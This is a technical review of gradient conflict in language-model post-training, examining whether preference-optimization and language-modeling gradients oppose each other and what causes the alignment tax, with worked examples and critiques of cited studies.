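Unless both gradients vanish, they point in opposite directions, so their cosine is −1. This is a special case of a rule in Peitz and Hotegni's *Multi-objective Deep Learning* (2024). For any number of smooth losses, some weighted average of the gradients is zero at every Pareto optimum. Dividing the equation above by $1 + \gamma$ gives that average for the two losses here. Points where such an average exists are called Pareto-stationary.

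A toy problem shows how the cosine falls during training. One loss is half the squared distance to the point $(1, 0)$, and the other is half the squared distance to $(-1, 0)$. Starting from $(0, 10)$ with $\gamma = 1$, gradient descent moves straight down toward $(0, 0)$, the best equal-weight compromise. The cosine begins at 0.98 because both targets lie in almost the same direction. It reaches zero at $(0, 1)$, 90% of the way, then −0.6 at $(0, 0.5)$ and −1 at the end. Gradient descent works correctly throughout, so increasing conflict late in training is expected and doesn't show that fixed weighting has failed.

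At $(0, 0.5)$ a step straight down still improves both losses, and the conflict only slows training. At $(0, 0)$ any small step that improves one loss worsens the other. No optimizer can remove this trade-off, whether it edits gradients or changes weights as it goes. It can only stop at a different compromise, which a different $\gamma$ would also do in this example. (Peitz and Hotegni's survey notes that weighted sums work less well when the Pareto front is not convex.)

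Overcoming the trade-off requires changing the network, the data or the losses. A network flexible enough to treat chats and ordinary text separately might reach a point where both gradients are zero, and the Pareto front would then shrink to a single outcome.

Longer training helps show whether the model has reached the Pareto front. If both losses keep falling on held-out data, the model had not reached it, and the conflict was slowing training. If one loss falls only when the other rises, the model may be moving along the front, although too high a learning rate can produce the same pattern.

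### Three conditions for harm

Yu, Kumar and colleagues, who proposed the best-known method for removing conflicts, write that conflicting gradients "are not detrimental on their own", since the sum of the gradients is still the correct direction for lowering the sum of the losses. They hypothesize that harm occurs only when the gradients conflict, one is much longer than the other, and the losses have high positive curvature, meaning that their slopes change quickly along the step. The formulas for a small step then overstate the improvement in the dominant objective and understate the damage to the other.

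Suppose the preference gradient in the earlier example were longer, at $(10, 0)$, with $\gamma = 1$ and a learning rate of 0.01. The formulas predict that the preference loss will fall by 0.94 and the language modeling loss will rise by 0.05. But if both losses curve upward along the step with a second derivative of 90, curvature adds half the second derivative times the squared length of the step, about 0.40, to each loss. The preference loss then falls by only 0.54 and the language modeling loss rises by 0.45, so the total falls by only 0.09.

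Two of the three conditions have simple remedies. Raising $\gamma$ to 10 makes the weighted gradients equally long, so both losses fall to first order. Cutting the learning rate to 0.001 at the original weight reduces the curvature term a hundredfold. Tuning both settings deals with much of the problem before the developer edits any gradient.

Yu, Kumar and colleagues also prove that their method, PCGrad, which removes from each conflicting gradient the part that opposes the other, gives a lower total loss after one step than the plain sum does, under certain conditions. One is that the cosine must satisfy

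$$\cos\phi \le -\frac{2\,\lVert g_1\rVert\,\lVert g_2\rVert}{\lVert g_1\rVert^2 + \lVert g_2\rVert^2}$$

When the gradients have equal length, the right-hand side is −1, so the theorem applies only if they point in exactly opposite directions. When one gradient is ten times longer than the other, a cosine of −0.2 satisfies the inequality.

The theorem also requires a learning rate of at least $2/(\ell - \xi L)$, where $\ell$ is a lower bound on the curvature along the plain step, $L$ is an upper bound on curvature anywhere, and $\xi$ is a non-negative number that depends on the angle and the lengths. A plain step with a learning rate above $2/\ell$ overshoots so far that the total loss ends no lower than it began, so the guarantee applies only where the learning rate is already too high for ordinary training. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. PCGrad may therefore help when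 they aren't met, but this theorem is no reason to expect it.

The paper's experimental evidence for the three conditions comes from the first 100 iterations of training a simulated robot arm on two tasks, reaching and pressing a button. Curvature stayed positive and increased. When gradients conflicted, the condition on angle and length held most of the time until the model trained with PCGrad began to learn the second task, and less often after that. This timing fits the hypothesis, but two robot tasks are limited evidence about language models.

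Gradients of unequal length can do harm even when they don't conflict. Rao and Rachuri (2026), in *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?*, applied DPO to Janus-Pro, a model that both answers questions about images and generates images. An image takes 576 tokens and a text answer roughly 30 to 100, and DPO sums over tokens, so in the 7-billion-parameter version the image-generation gradient was about 14 times longer than the question-answering gradient. The two gradients were almost perpendicular. Training on question answering alone raised the score on that task by 0.26 on a six-point scale, but training on both tasks with equal weights erased the gain. PPO-ptx has the same normalization problem, and the remedy is to choose a better weight.

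Gradient conflict can slow optimization without weakening the resulting skills. In *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024) compared models trained on one task with models trained on several, using image datasets and GLUE, a collection of eight language tasks. When they compared models at equal training loss, any benefit or harm from joint training appeared in test performance within a few epochs, long before training converged. More conflict was associated with worse optimization but had little or no correlation with test performance. The datasets are much smaller than a pretraining corpus, and none involves preferences. Still, the alignment tax is a drop in test performance, so a negative cosine between gradients during training is at best indirect evidence of one.

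### Measuring the angle

The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions averages zero, with a typical magnitude of $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.001 for a million parameters. It is equally likely to be positive or negative, so unrelated objectives "conflict" in about half of all measurements.

Negative cosines in about half of gradient comparisons are not, on their own, evidence of a systematic conflict. The sizes of the cosines and whether their average differs from zero matter more. In a robotics study, *Sharing Corrections across Tasks* (2026), the gradients for 112 tasks form 6,216 pairs, and between 48.4% and 49.5% of these had negative cosines under three training recipes. Yet the combined gradient was between 0.98 and 1.07 times as long as it would have been with perpendicular gradients, so almost nothing canceled. Yu, Wang and colleagues found a similar share of negative cosines,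 48.2% of the mini-batches in one training log.

Sampling noise makes those sizes harder to interpret. A training step uses a small sample of data, so its gradient equals the true gradient plus sampling error. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) models the cosine between the estimated and true gradients, for an unbiased estimate in reinforcement learning, as about $1/\sqrt{1 + v/B}$, where $B$ is the batch size and $v$ measures how much single-response gradients vary. If $v$ is 99 times $B$, the cosine is about 0.1.

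Independent errors in two gradients add to their lengths but, on average, nothing to their inner product, so noise pulls the measured cosine toward zero. Comparing independent batches from the same objective shows by how much. If such batches have an average cosine of $r_1$ for one objective and $r_2$ for the other, then roughly

$$\text{measured cosine} \approx \text{true cosine} \times \sqrt{r_1 r_2}$$

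Rao and Rachuri made this comparison, using one preference pair per batch. In the 7-billion-parameter model, gradients from batches of the same task had average cosines of 0.040 for question answering and 0.006 for image generation. By the formula above, even perfectly opposed tasks would have shown a cosine of only about −0.015. The average between tasks was −0.0001, with negative cosines in 47.5% of batches, so the true gradients appear nearly perpendicular. The 1-billion-parameter model averaged −0.003, with negative cosines in 79.8% of batches. Rao and Rachuri call this conflict mild, but if the smaller model's gradients were about as noisy as the larger model's, the true cosine would be near −0.2.

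Noise also makes a single measurement unreliable. *GradAlign* (2026), a method for selecting reinforcement learning data, estimated the same cosines twice with different random seeds on a 1.5-billion-parameter math model. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.30 with 32 responses per problem, 0.49 with 128 and 0.79 with 512. A method that checks for conflict at every step on a small batch will often react to sampling error.

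Zero isn't always the right baseline for the cosine between two gradients. *LESSER* (2026), a paper on selecting post-training data, reports a median cosine of 0.81 between random batches of 128 examples, and subtracts the average random-batch gradient before comparing gradients. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) offers a theoretical reason for such a shared direction. Under its assumptions, next-token gradients from different tasks share a large component, which averaging preserves. In GRPO the same component cancels because the advantages within a group sum to zero. If so, a cosine between the gradients of two next-token losses is not comparable with one between the gradients of a next-token loss and a reinforcement learning loss.

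Gradients can also conflict within a single objective. In *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning*, Elich, Kirchdorfer and colleagues (2023) measured the cosine between gradients for different tasks on the same image and for different images on the same task. Neither kind of pair conflicted consistently more than the other. On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, the variation between tasks fell entirely within the variation between images. The tasks did differ in gradient length, and the relative difference stayed similar throughout training, which favors a fixed weight.

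Whether gradients conflict can also depend on whether they are compared across the whole model or layer by layer. The inner product for the whole model is the sum of the inner products for its layers. If one layer contributes −0.5 and the rest contribute 0.6, the total is 0.1, so the model as a whole shows no conflict even though that layer does. For a small step of plain gradient descent, only the total affects the losses. The values for individual layers matter for methods that edit each layer separately and for optimizers that scale layers differently.

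Adam does exactly that, because it rescales every parameter's step separately. Liu, Saluja and colleagues (2026), in *MAdam*, write the resulting change in a loss with gradient $g_i$ as

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_i \approx -\eta\; g_i^{\top} M^{-1} m$$

where $m$ is Adam's running average of past gradients and $M$ is a diagonal matrix of the scales it divides by. The scaling can reverse a conclusion drawn from raw gradients. The gradients $(1, 1)$ and $(-0.6, 0.8)$ have a positive inner product of 0.2. If Adam doubles the step for the first parameter, the sum becomes $-1.2 + 0.8 = -0.4$, and the two objectives now conflict.

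Liu and colleagues prove that a reversal from a positive cosine $c$ requires the largest scale in $M$ to be at least $(1+c)/(1-c)$ times the smallest. That ratio is 3 for a cosine of 0.5 and 19 for 0.9, and Adam's scales routinely span several orders of magnitude. The proof shows that a reversal is possible, but it doesn't show how often one happens in practice.

Momentum causes a related problem. According to *Cautious Conflict-Free Inverse Gradient Methods* (2026), a direction that conflicts with no objective can come to conflict with one inside Adam, because the running average still contains older gradients that did conflict. A developer can test for harm more directly, without measuring angles, by taking one Adam step with the language modeling gradient and one without it, both from the same model and optimizer state, then comparing the preference and language modeling losses of the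 two resulting models on a large held-out sample.

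## Measured conflict in language model post-training

No published work appears to measure the angle between an RLHF or DPO gradient and the gradient of the language modeling loss on pretraining text. This is surprising, because the measurement would take little extra compute. PPO-ptx already computes both gradients for every minibatch, so Ouyang and colleagues could have measured the angle by saving a copy of one before adding the other. Sun and colleagues came closer, with a method that calculates at every step how much of a safety gradient lies along gradients from general data. They call interference between the two a "concrete, testable mechanism" behind part of the alignment tax, but they report only benchmark scores and leave "gradient-conflict diagnostics" to future work.

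Published studies have measured conflict between SFT and reinforcement learning, between reinforcement learning and distillation, between one DPO objective and another, and between the two halves of the DPO loss. None of these pairs includes a loss on ordinary web text, so they are all proxies for the conflict between preference optimization and language modeling.

### Conflict rates near one half

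Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decouple before Integration*, compared SFT with GRPO on math problems using Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They trained on both losses together for 100 steps and recorded a "gradient conflict ratio", which averaged 0.505 overall and between 0.499 and 0.513 in each ten-step window. They concluded that the two objectives conflict persistently, but unrelated gradients would also give a ratio of one half throughout training.

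The ratio is probably the share of parameters for which the two gradients have opposite signs. It must be a share within each step, because ten yes-or-no readings can only average to a multiple of 0.1, which rules out a value like 0.499. If the gradient entries follow a joint normal distribution centered on zero, a share $s$ of opposite signs corresponds to a cosine of $\cos(\pi s)$. The overall mean of 0.505 then gives a cosine of about −0.016, and the highest window gives −0.04. These values don't show a stronger conflict, though sampling noise may hide one.

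Yuan, Xiao and colleagues also compared the total weight changes from SFT alone and from reinforcement learning alone. The two changes had opposite signs for 44.91% of parameters, which they describe as severe interference. Unrelated changes would have opposite signs about half the time, so these agreed slightly more often than chance, unless many weights did not move at all. When they kept only the largest 10% of entries in each change, the share of opposite signs among the remaining reinforcement learning entries fell from 48.33% to 7.1%. Most of that drop occurs because the discarded SFT entries are set to zero and so have no sign. Even two unrelated sets of large entries would show opposite signs only about 5% of the time.

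The clearest result from Yuan, Xiao and colleagues is that the SFT weight change was roughly 30 times longer than the reinforcement learning one, so simply adding the two gives a model dominated by SFT. They measured this gap in public checkpoints, and part of it may reflect training settings. In the models they trained themselves, the SFT learning rate was 50 times the GRPO rate, and with Adam a higher learning rate moves the weights further whatever the loss.

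Yu, Wang and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with distillation, which trains a model to match a teacher's token probabilities. The teacher was the same model with written advice added to its prompt. They logged both gradients while Qwen3-1.7B learned to buy products in WebShop, a simulated online store. The cosine between the two gradients was negative in 1,322 of 2,741 minibatch records (48.2%). If the records were independent, chance would give 50% with a standard error of about one percentage point, so this result is, if anything, faint evidence that the gradients agree.

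They also show that distillation slows progress on the reinforcement learning loss in the conflicting records, which follows from the definition of conflict. By the same definition, it must speed up progress in the records with positive cosines. The net effect over a whole run depends on the average inner product, which can't be calculated from the conflict rate alone. Their plot of cosine sizes covers only the negative cases, so it doesn't show whether the gains and losses cancel.

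Treating every negative cosine as harmful can discard useful training signal. *GTA* (2025), which trains text classifiers with SFT and reinforcement learning together, drops the SFT loss from any update where the inner product of the two gradients is not positive. If the gradients were unrelated, this rule would drop the SFT loss from about half of the updates.

### Whether a common objective rules out conflict

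Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, take the opposite position on SFT and reinforcement learning. They argue that both serve one objective and so can share a loss "without intrinsic conflict". Their objective rewards good responses and penalizes divergence from a set of demonstrations:

$$\mathcal{J}_\mu(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] - \mu\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{demo}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big)$$

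Here $\pi_{\text{demo}}$ is the distribution of the demonstrations and $\mu$ is a constant. The KL term equals the next-token loss on the demonstrations, up to a constant independent of the model. The objective therefore uses fixed weighting, with $\mu$ as the mixing weight. It is much like PPO-ptx, but uses demonstrations instead of pretraining text and omits the usual KL penalty.

Its gradient is a sum of two terms:

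$$\nabla \mathcal{J}_\mu = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \mu\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{demo}}}\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Lv and colleagues also show that the gradients of SFT, PPO, GRPO and several related methods have the same form. Each is the gradient of a response's probability, multiplied by an advantage and divided by a reference probability, sometimes with a mask that switches off unsafe updates. This shared form is useful for comparing algorithms, but it does not determine the angle between two gradients. Any two losses can be added to make a common objective, even unrelated ones. With any fixed weighting, their gradients are opposed at the optimum unless both are zero.

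A question with two possible answers, A and B, shows when the claim holds. Suppose the reward is 1 for A and 0 for B, 60% of the demonstrations give A, and $\mu = 1$. The model has one parameter, the log-odds of A, and $p$ is the resulting probability. The reward term of the gradient is then $p(1-p)$, and the demonstration term is $0.6 - p$. While $p$ is below 0.6, both terms raise it. Above 0.6 they have opposite signs, and training settles at $p = \sqrt{0.6}$, or about 0.77, where the reward term is about 0.17 and the demonstration term about −0.17. If every demonstration gave A, the demonstration term would be $1 - p$ and the two terms would never have opposite signs.

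The claim that the language modeling and reward gradients agree is reasonable when all the demonstrations are high-reward responses, as they might be in a set of correct math solutions. The agreement then comes from the data. Web text contains many continuations that a reward model would score poorly, and a common objective is no reason to expect the language modeling gradient on web text to agree with the reward gradient.

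### Why reinforcement learning gradients tend to be perpendicular

*SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* contains the most detailed attempt to explain why some post-training gradients interfere and others don't. The researchers trained a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on math, science, logic and coding tasks. Training on the four tasks in turn with SFT lowered accuracy on logic puzzles from 31.0% to 9.0% and on math from 83.1% to 78.2%. Training in turn with GRPO raised all four scores, including logic to 43.0% and science from 34.9% to 49.3%.

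Training on a single task showed the same contrast. SFT raised scores on the training task by an average of 4.0 points but lowered scores on the other tasks by an average of 5.1. GRPO raised scores by 6.8 points on the training task and 2.3 on the others.

The proposed explanation starts from GRPO's advantages. Each of the $G$ responses in a group gets an advantage $A_k$, its reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation, so the advantages sum to zero. Write $S_k$ for the gradient of the log-probability of response $k$, and $\bar S$ for the average of these gradients over the group. Subtracting $\bar S$ from each one then changes nothing:

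$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G} A_k S_k = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G} A_k \left(S_k - \bar S\right)$$

For example, two correct and two wrong responses might have advantages of 1, 1, −1 and −1. If all four gradients contain the same component, such as one that makes the model more likely to write in complete sentences, that component cancels because the correct responses add it twice and the wrong ones subtract it twice. SFT has no negative weights, so it keeps the shared component, and gradients from different tasks overlap.

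One theorem gives upper bounds on the size of the inner product between two tasks' gradients. The SFT bound depends on the full length of the likelihood gradients, while the GRPO bound depends only on how much those gradients vary within a group. The GRPO bound is lower, but the same variation also limits the length of the GRPO gradient. The theorem does not bound the cosine, because two short gradients can have a small inner product and still point in opposite directions. Adam also removes much of the benefit of a short gradient because it rescales the steps.

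Using 200 samples per task, the researchers found cosines between different tasks' gradients of about 0.1 for SFT and 0.001 for reinforcement learning. They compared likelihood gradients before any advantage weighting, so advantages can't explain why the reinforcement learning gradients were almost perpendicular. A likelier cause is that the model generated the responses itself. For any prompt, the log-probability gradients of a model's own samples have an expected value of zero, so they have no systematic direction for two tasks to share.

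The experiments compare tasks under the same kind of loss (math SFT with science SFT, or math GRPO with science GRPO), not a GRPO gradient with a next-token gradient. The word "conflict" in the title also refers to test scores. The SFT gradients had a cosine of 0.1, which is positive, so they didn't conflict by the usual definition, even though training on the tasks in turn destroyed earlier skills. One reason may be that the SFT weight changes were more than 200 times larger in norm than the GRPO ones, and the angle between two gradients predicts only the effect of a small step.

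The cancellation argument does extend to the missing pair. Let $g_d$ be the gradient of the log-probability of a web page. Ignoring the KL penalty and clipping, the inner product between the GRPO and language modeling gradients has the same sign as

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G} A_k \,\langle S_k, g_d\rangle$$

Because the advantages sum to zero, this inner product is a covariance. It is positive when the better-rewarded responses in a group have gradients that agree more with the web page's gradient, and negative when the reverse is true. Any agreement with the page that all the responses share cancels out. This makes a small inner product plausible, but it could have either sign, and the sign could differ between, say, an encyclopedia article and a page of insults.

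*From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning that removes the prompt from the update, provides partial evidence about the terms $\langle S_k, g_d\rangle$. It compared the gradients of a response's log-probability with and without the prompt and found that their inner product was consistently non-negative. This comparison is relevant because a response without its prompt looks a little like a pretraining document. But both gradients come from the same words, so agreement is expected. Even if the inner product were positive for every response, the values would still cancel in the sum above if they were equal.

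### Forgetting without measured opposition

In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) tested whether opposing gradients cause a model to lose one preference while it learns another. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on one objective and then on a second, using four datasets and both orders. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, which had 84 million parameters in this case. During the second stage, they compared the current DPO gradient with the gradient of the earlier objective on a fixed batch.

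The margin in the table below is $\beta m_\theta$ averaged over held-out pairs, with the original model as the reference. Accuracy is the share of pairs for which the model favors the preferred response more strongly than the original model did, so 50% means no change. Both columns describe the earlier objective before and after the second stage.

| Dataset and order | Mean cosine | Margin | Accuracy (%) |
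|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: harmless, then helpful | −0.004 | 0.925 → 0.707 | 67.0 → 61.4 |
| HH-RLHF: helpful, then harmless | −0.007 | 0.731 → 0.228 | 66.1 → 55.4 |
| HelpSteer2: verbosity, then coherence | 0.000 | 4.048 → 3.776 | 86.1 → 80.1 |
| HelpSteer2: coherence, then verbosity | −0.002 | 0.925 → 0.720 | 66.0 → 57.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: harmless, then helpful | −0.003 | 14.071 → 16.930 | 95.6 → 95.9 |
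| PKU-SafeRLHF: helpful, then harmless | +0.028 | 0.622 → 1.230 | 67.3 → 57.4 |
| UltraFeedback: instructions, then honesty | +0.004 | 8.195 → 15.114 | 85.1 → 87.8 |
| UltraFeedback: honesty, then instructions | −0.001 | 5.331 → 13.114 | 82.4 → 84.1 |

Forgetting was substantial in some runs. Harmlessness training on HH-RLHF erased 69% of the helpfulness margin, with the largest losses on pairs where the model had been most confident. All the cosines were close to zero, so Bhandari and colleagues conclude that direct opposition is probably not the main cause. They suggest indirect causes, including drift in the model's internal representations, a stronger training signal for one objective, and the lack of further training on the earlier data. They call this evidence suggestive, partly because they measured only the LoRA parameters.

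The UltraFeedback rows cast doubt on that conclusion. Training on instruction following alone raised honesty accuracy from 50% to 84.3%, so these two objectives clearly help each other and their gradients should agree, but the measured cosines were 0.004 and −0.001. If the measurement can't detect agreement this strong, a near-zero cosine on HH-RLHF is poor evidence that conflict was absent. Scores after the first stage suggest that the HH-RLHF objectives do conflict. Training on harmlessness alone lowered helpfulness accuracy from 50% to 38.1%, and training on helpfulness alone lowered harmlessness accuracy to 41.1%.

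The path the parameters take also matters, because over many small steps the total change in a margin equals the sum of the inner products between the margin's gradient and each parameter movement. The helpfulness margin would not have changed if every movement had been perpendicular to its gradient. Drift and conflict are therefore hard to separate, and drift can also produce conflict. A model near the optimum for its first objective has almost no gradient on it, but as the second stage moves the parameters away, the first loss rises and its gradient begins to oppose further movement in the same direction.

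Sampling noise could explain why the measured cosines are so small. At face value, a cosine of −0.007 over the 281 steps of an HH-RLHF stage undoes about as much as two steps directly against the earlier objective, which seems too little to erase most of a margin. But the steps that built the margin also followed noisy gradients. If two batches of the same objective had a cosine of only 0.04 here, the higher of Rao and Rachuri's two same-task figures, a measured −0.007 would correspond to a true cosine of about −0.18. Bhandari and colleagues' table has no same-objective comparison to settle this, and each of its cosines averages only five to eight readings.

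*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) compared training gradients with the direction from a safety-trained model back to its pretrained version. Over all parameters, the cosines were about 0.006, even where the two had a statistically significant relationship. Within a layer, limiting the comparison to the 1,000 parameters that safety training had changed most raised a typical cosine from 0.029 to 0.119, while the correlation stayed similar. The size of a cosine thus depends heavily on which parameters are included.

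In a second diagnostic, Bhandari and colleagues compared the LoRA parameters at the end of the first stage with the movement during the second, and again found them at right angles. This comparison is probably not very informative. LoRA software normally gives half of the added matrices random starting values, and with their settings those values alone would have a length of about 48.9. The reported lengths after the first stage run from 48.8 to 49.4, so the first-stage parameters are mostly their random starting values, and nearly any later movement would be perpendicular to those.

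### Conflict inside the preference loss

The best-documented conflict in preference training is between the two halves of the DPO loss. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call the effect gradient entanglement. After one small step on a single pair, the two log-probabilities change by

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \approx C\left(\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\right)$$

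$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \approx C\left(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \lVert g_l\rVert^2\right)$$

where $C = \eta\beta\sigma(-\beta m_\theta)$ is positive. The margin between them always grows or stays level, since subtracting the second line from the first gives $C\lVert g_w - g_l\rVert^2$. But the individual probabilities can go either way. The preferred response gains only if $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$ is smaller than $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$, and the rejected one loses only if it is smaller than $\lVert g_l\rVert^2$.

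Suppose $g_w$ has length 1, $g_l$ has length 2, and the cosine between them is 0.7. Their inner product is 1.4, so the log-probability of the preferred response falls by $0.4C$ and that of the rejected response by $2.6C$. The DPO loss falls even though both responses become less likely. If the lengths are swapped, both responses become more likely, which is a concern in safety training, where the rejected response may be dangerous. Neither problem occurs when the gradients have equal length, however similar their directions. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues therefore suggest reweighting the two terms by gradient length.

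The problem therefore arises only when the two gradients have similar directions and different magnitudes. Similar directions are common because preferred and rejected responses often share most of their words. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that the gradients of two different one-word answers have a negative inner product, so DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, as intended. Under further assumptions, they show that when two longer responses differ in a single word, the preferred response's probability rises at that word and falls at every shared word after it.

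In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-2 small, an early and very small language model, to label the sentiment of tweets. When the answers were just "Positive" and "Negative", the preferred answer became more likely. When both answers continued with the same words, such as "sentiment based on my judgement", the preferred answer became less likely, and longer shared endings made the drop larger. The gradients for "positive" and "negative" opposed each other, while the gradients for some words that appeared in both answers had cosines near 1.

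Larger models behaved similarly on a dataset of summaries. In both Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, DPO tended to lower the probability of preferred and rejected summaries together, and the gradient for the rejected summary often had the larger norm. DPO can therefore raise the next-token loss on its own preferred responses, so it does conflict with an SFT-type loss in practice. But this conflict arises from words the two responses share. A web page has no such connection to the pair, so these results don't show whether DPO also conflicts with the language modeling loss on pretraining text.

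*SynPO* (2025) later reported the same imbalance in DPO training for video captioning, where the rejected gradient consistently outweighed the preferred one as training went on. It argues that this may gradually weaken a model's language abilities.

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) describes a different failure of relative margins. If the reference model strongly favors the rejected response, the DPO loss can fall while the trained model still favors it. Suppose the rejected response starts with a log-probability 5 higher than the preferred one, and training cuts the gap to 1. The margin $m_\theta$ is now 4, but the model is still more likely to produce the rejected response. The paper proves that such models exist and argues that training can get stuck there as the gradient weakens, by an amount that depends on $\beta$. In this example, the gradient factor $\sigma(-\beta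 m_\theta)$ falls from 0.5 to 0.40 with $\beta = 0.1$ and to 0.02 with $\beta = 1$.

Adding a likelihood term on the preferred response, as Meta did for Llama 3, makes that response more likely to gain probability. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues tested four methods with such a term and saw this in all of them. Their conditions also imply that extra weight on the preferred response's gradient, $g_w$, pushes up the rejected response's probability when the two gradients are similar. With Meta's settings, and the likelihood term summed over tokens, the preferred gradient starts with five times the weight of the rejected one. If the two gradients are equally long, the rejected response then loses probability only when their cosine is below 0.2, whereas plain DPO would lower it at any cosine below 1.

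## Causes of the alignment tax other than opposing gradients

A method that removes gradient conflict can recover only the part of the alignment tax that conflict causes. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, argue that this part is nearly all of it. They train reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, to handle harmful requests safely. At each step they compare a joint update on safety and reasoning with an update on reasoning alone. The difference in reasoning performance is

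$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = -\eta\,\langle g_s, g_r\rangle + O(\eta^2)$$

where $g_s$ and $g_r$ are the gradients of the safety and reasoning losses. They conclude that removing the opposing part of the safety gradient effectively eliminates the tax.

The formula is correct but does little to identify the cause of the tax, because any rise in a loss can be written as a sum of such inner products, whatever caused it. A model with no spare capacity and a dataset of badly chosen responses can both produce negative inner products, yet they need different remedies. The formula also does not account for benchmark scores that fall while the underlying loss stays the same. Because the method trains on math, code and other reasoning tasks alongside safety, replay could account for much of its success.

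A comparison by Kim and colleagues comes closer to a test. They ran DPO on 5% of the pairs in HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset, selected in several ways. One method, OGS, keeps examples whose gradients are perpendicular to a gradient from general-skills data. If gradient conflict caused most of the tax, training on the OGS selection should reduce general benchmark scores much less than training on a random 5%. Each cell below gives the points lost on general benchmarks, then the points gained in preference accuracy.

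| Training pairs | Llama, helpful | Llama, harmless | Qwen, helpful | Qwen, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.35 / 3.76 | 5.42 / 8.67 | 2.31 / 3.33 | 1.49 / 8.06 |
| Random 5% | 2.09 / 3.16 | 1.08 / 7.00 | 1.13 / 1.92 | 0.70 / 3.46 |
| OGS 5% | 1.07 / 2.09 | 1.62 / 6.17 | 0.83 / −0.26 | 2.03 / 3.94 |
| BALIGN 5% | 0.86 / 4.61 | 0.93 / 10.82 | 0.38 / 3.39 | 0.13 / 8.37 |

OGS lost less than random selection on helpfulness, where it also learned less, but lost more on harmlessness. The test is imperfect because OGS is a method for SFT data, so Kim and colleagues applied it only to the preferred responses, not to the DPO gradient.

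Kim and colleagues' own method, BALIGN, computes no gradients and lost the least in every column. It filters out pairs where the starting model already strongly favors one response, pairs of very unequal length, and pairs whose vocabulary resembles general-skills data. The first filter seems to matter a lot. When they split the data into fifths by the risk this filter targets, Llama lost 3.48 points on the riskiest fifth and 0.08 on the safest. Forgetting was about the same in the fifth with the most similar vocabulary (0.85) as in the least similar (0.95), although they had expected shared vocabulary to bring interfering gradients.

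### A model with no room left

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, cite estimates that a language model can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter. To show what happens near that limit, they fine-tuned two small models on Spanish, one pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter and the other, with 6 million parameters, on 100 billion tokens (17,000 per parameter). They penalized each model for changing its predictions on text it had generated earlier. The first model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The second improved at Spanish only by getting worse at English, and the strength of the penalty determined the balance between the two. Under a strong penalty, small or heavily trained models failed to reach the target Spanish loss within 100 passes over the data.

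Gradients do oppose each other at such a limit, so finding the cause requires training from scratch on both kinds of data rather than measuring the angle between the gradients. Marek and colleagues did this with mixtures of English and Spanish, and their small model could not reach a low loss on both languages at once. A larger model or a shorter period of pretraining can move the frontier outward.

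Limited model capacity probably doesn't explain the DPO losses in the table. A preference label carries at most one bit, so the labels for the 42,537 harmlessness pairs total about 5 kilobytes, while an 8-billion-parameter model can store about 2 gigabytes at 2 bits per parameter. The model may also learn the wording of the responses during DPO, which takes more capacity, but still far less than learning a new language.

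### Steps that are too large

Marek and colleagues also took small models with the same English loss and trained them to the same Spanish loss at different learning rates. Lower rates preserved more English, but below a certain rate, halving it again doubled the number of steps without preserving any more.

This plateau helps separate forgetting caused by large steps from forgetting caused by gradient conflict. In the formula above, the curvature term scales with $\eta^2$ per step. A run that covers the same distance needs about $1/\eta$ steps, so the sum of the curvature terms is proportional to $\eta$, while the sum of the inner products doesn't shrink as $\eta$ decreases. Forgetting that disappears at a lower learning rate therefore came from oversized steps, and only the forgetting that remains on the plateau is a candidate for gradient editing.

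*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) reports a less encouraging trade-off. In its SFT runs, a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ caused less forgetting than $10^{-4}$ but never reached the same performance on the new task, even with ten passes over the data instead of two. However, the product of learning rate and passes was still only half as large in the slower run, which by Marek and colleagues' rule needed about twenty passes.

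### No signal from the old data

A model can also forget because nothing in its training loss rewards remembering. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves this for a model that mixes a correct old distribution, with weight $w$, and a correct new one, with weight $1-w$. SFT on new data alone minimizes

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{new}} \,\|\, w\,p_{\text{old}} + (1-w)\,p_{\text{new}}\big)$$

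which is zero only at $w = 0$. Training erases the old component even though the model could keep both. If the two distributions don't overlap, adding the loss on old data with weight $\gamma$ moves the optimum to $w = \gamma/(1+\gamma)$, so a plain weighted sum is enough to preserve the old component.

Developers often lack the original pretraining data, but Marek and colleagues found that the model can generate a substitute for it. They freeze a copy of the model, sample text from it without a prompt, and penalize the KL divergence from the frozen copy to the current model on those samples. On average, this penalty has the same gradient as a next-token loss on the samples, but it is less noisy because it uses the frozen model's probabilities for every possible next token instead of only the sampled one.

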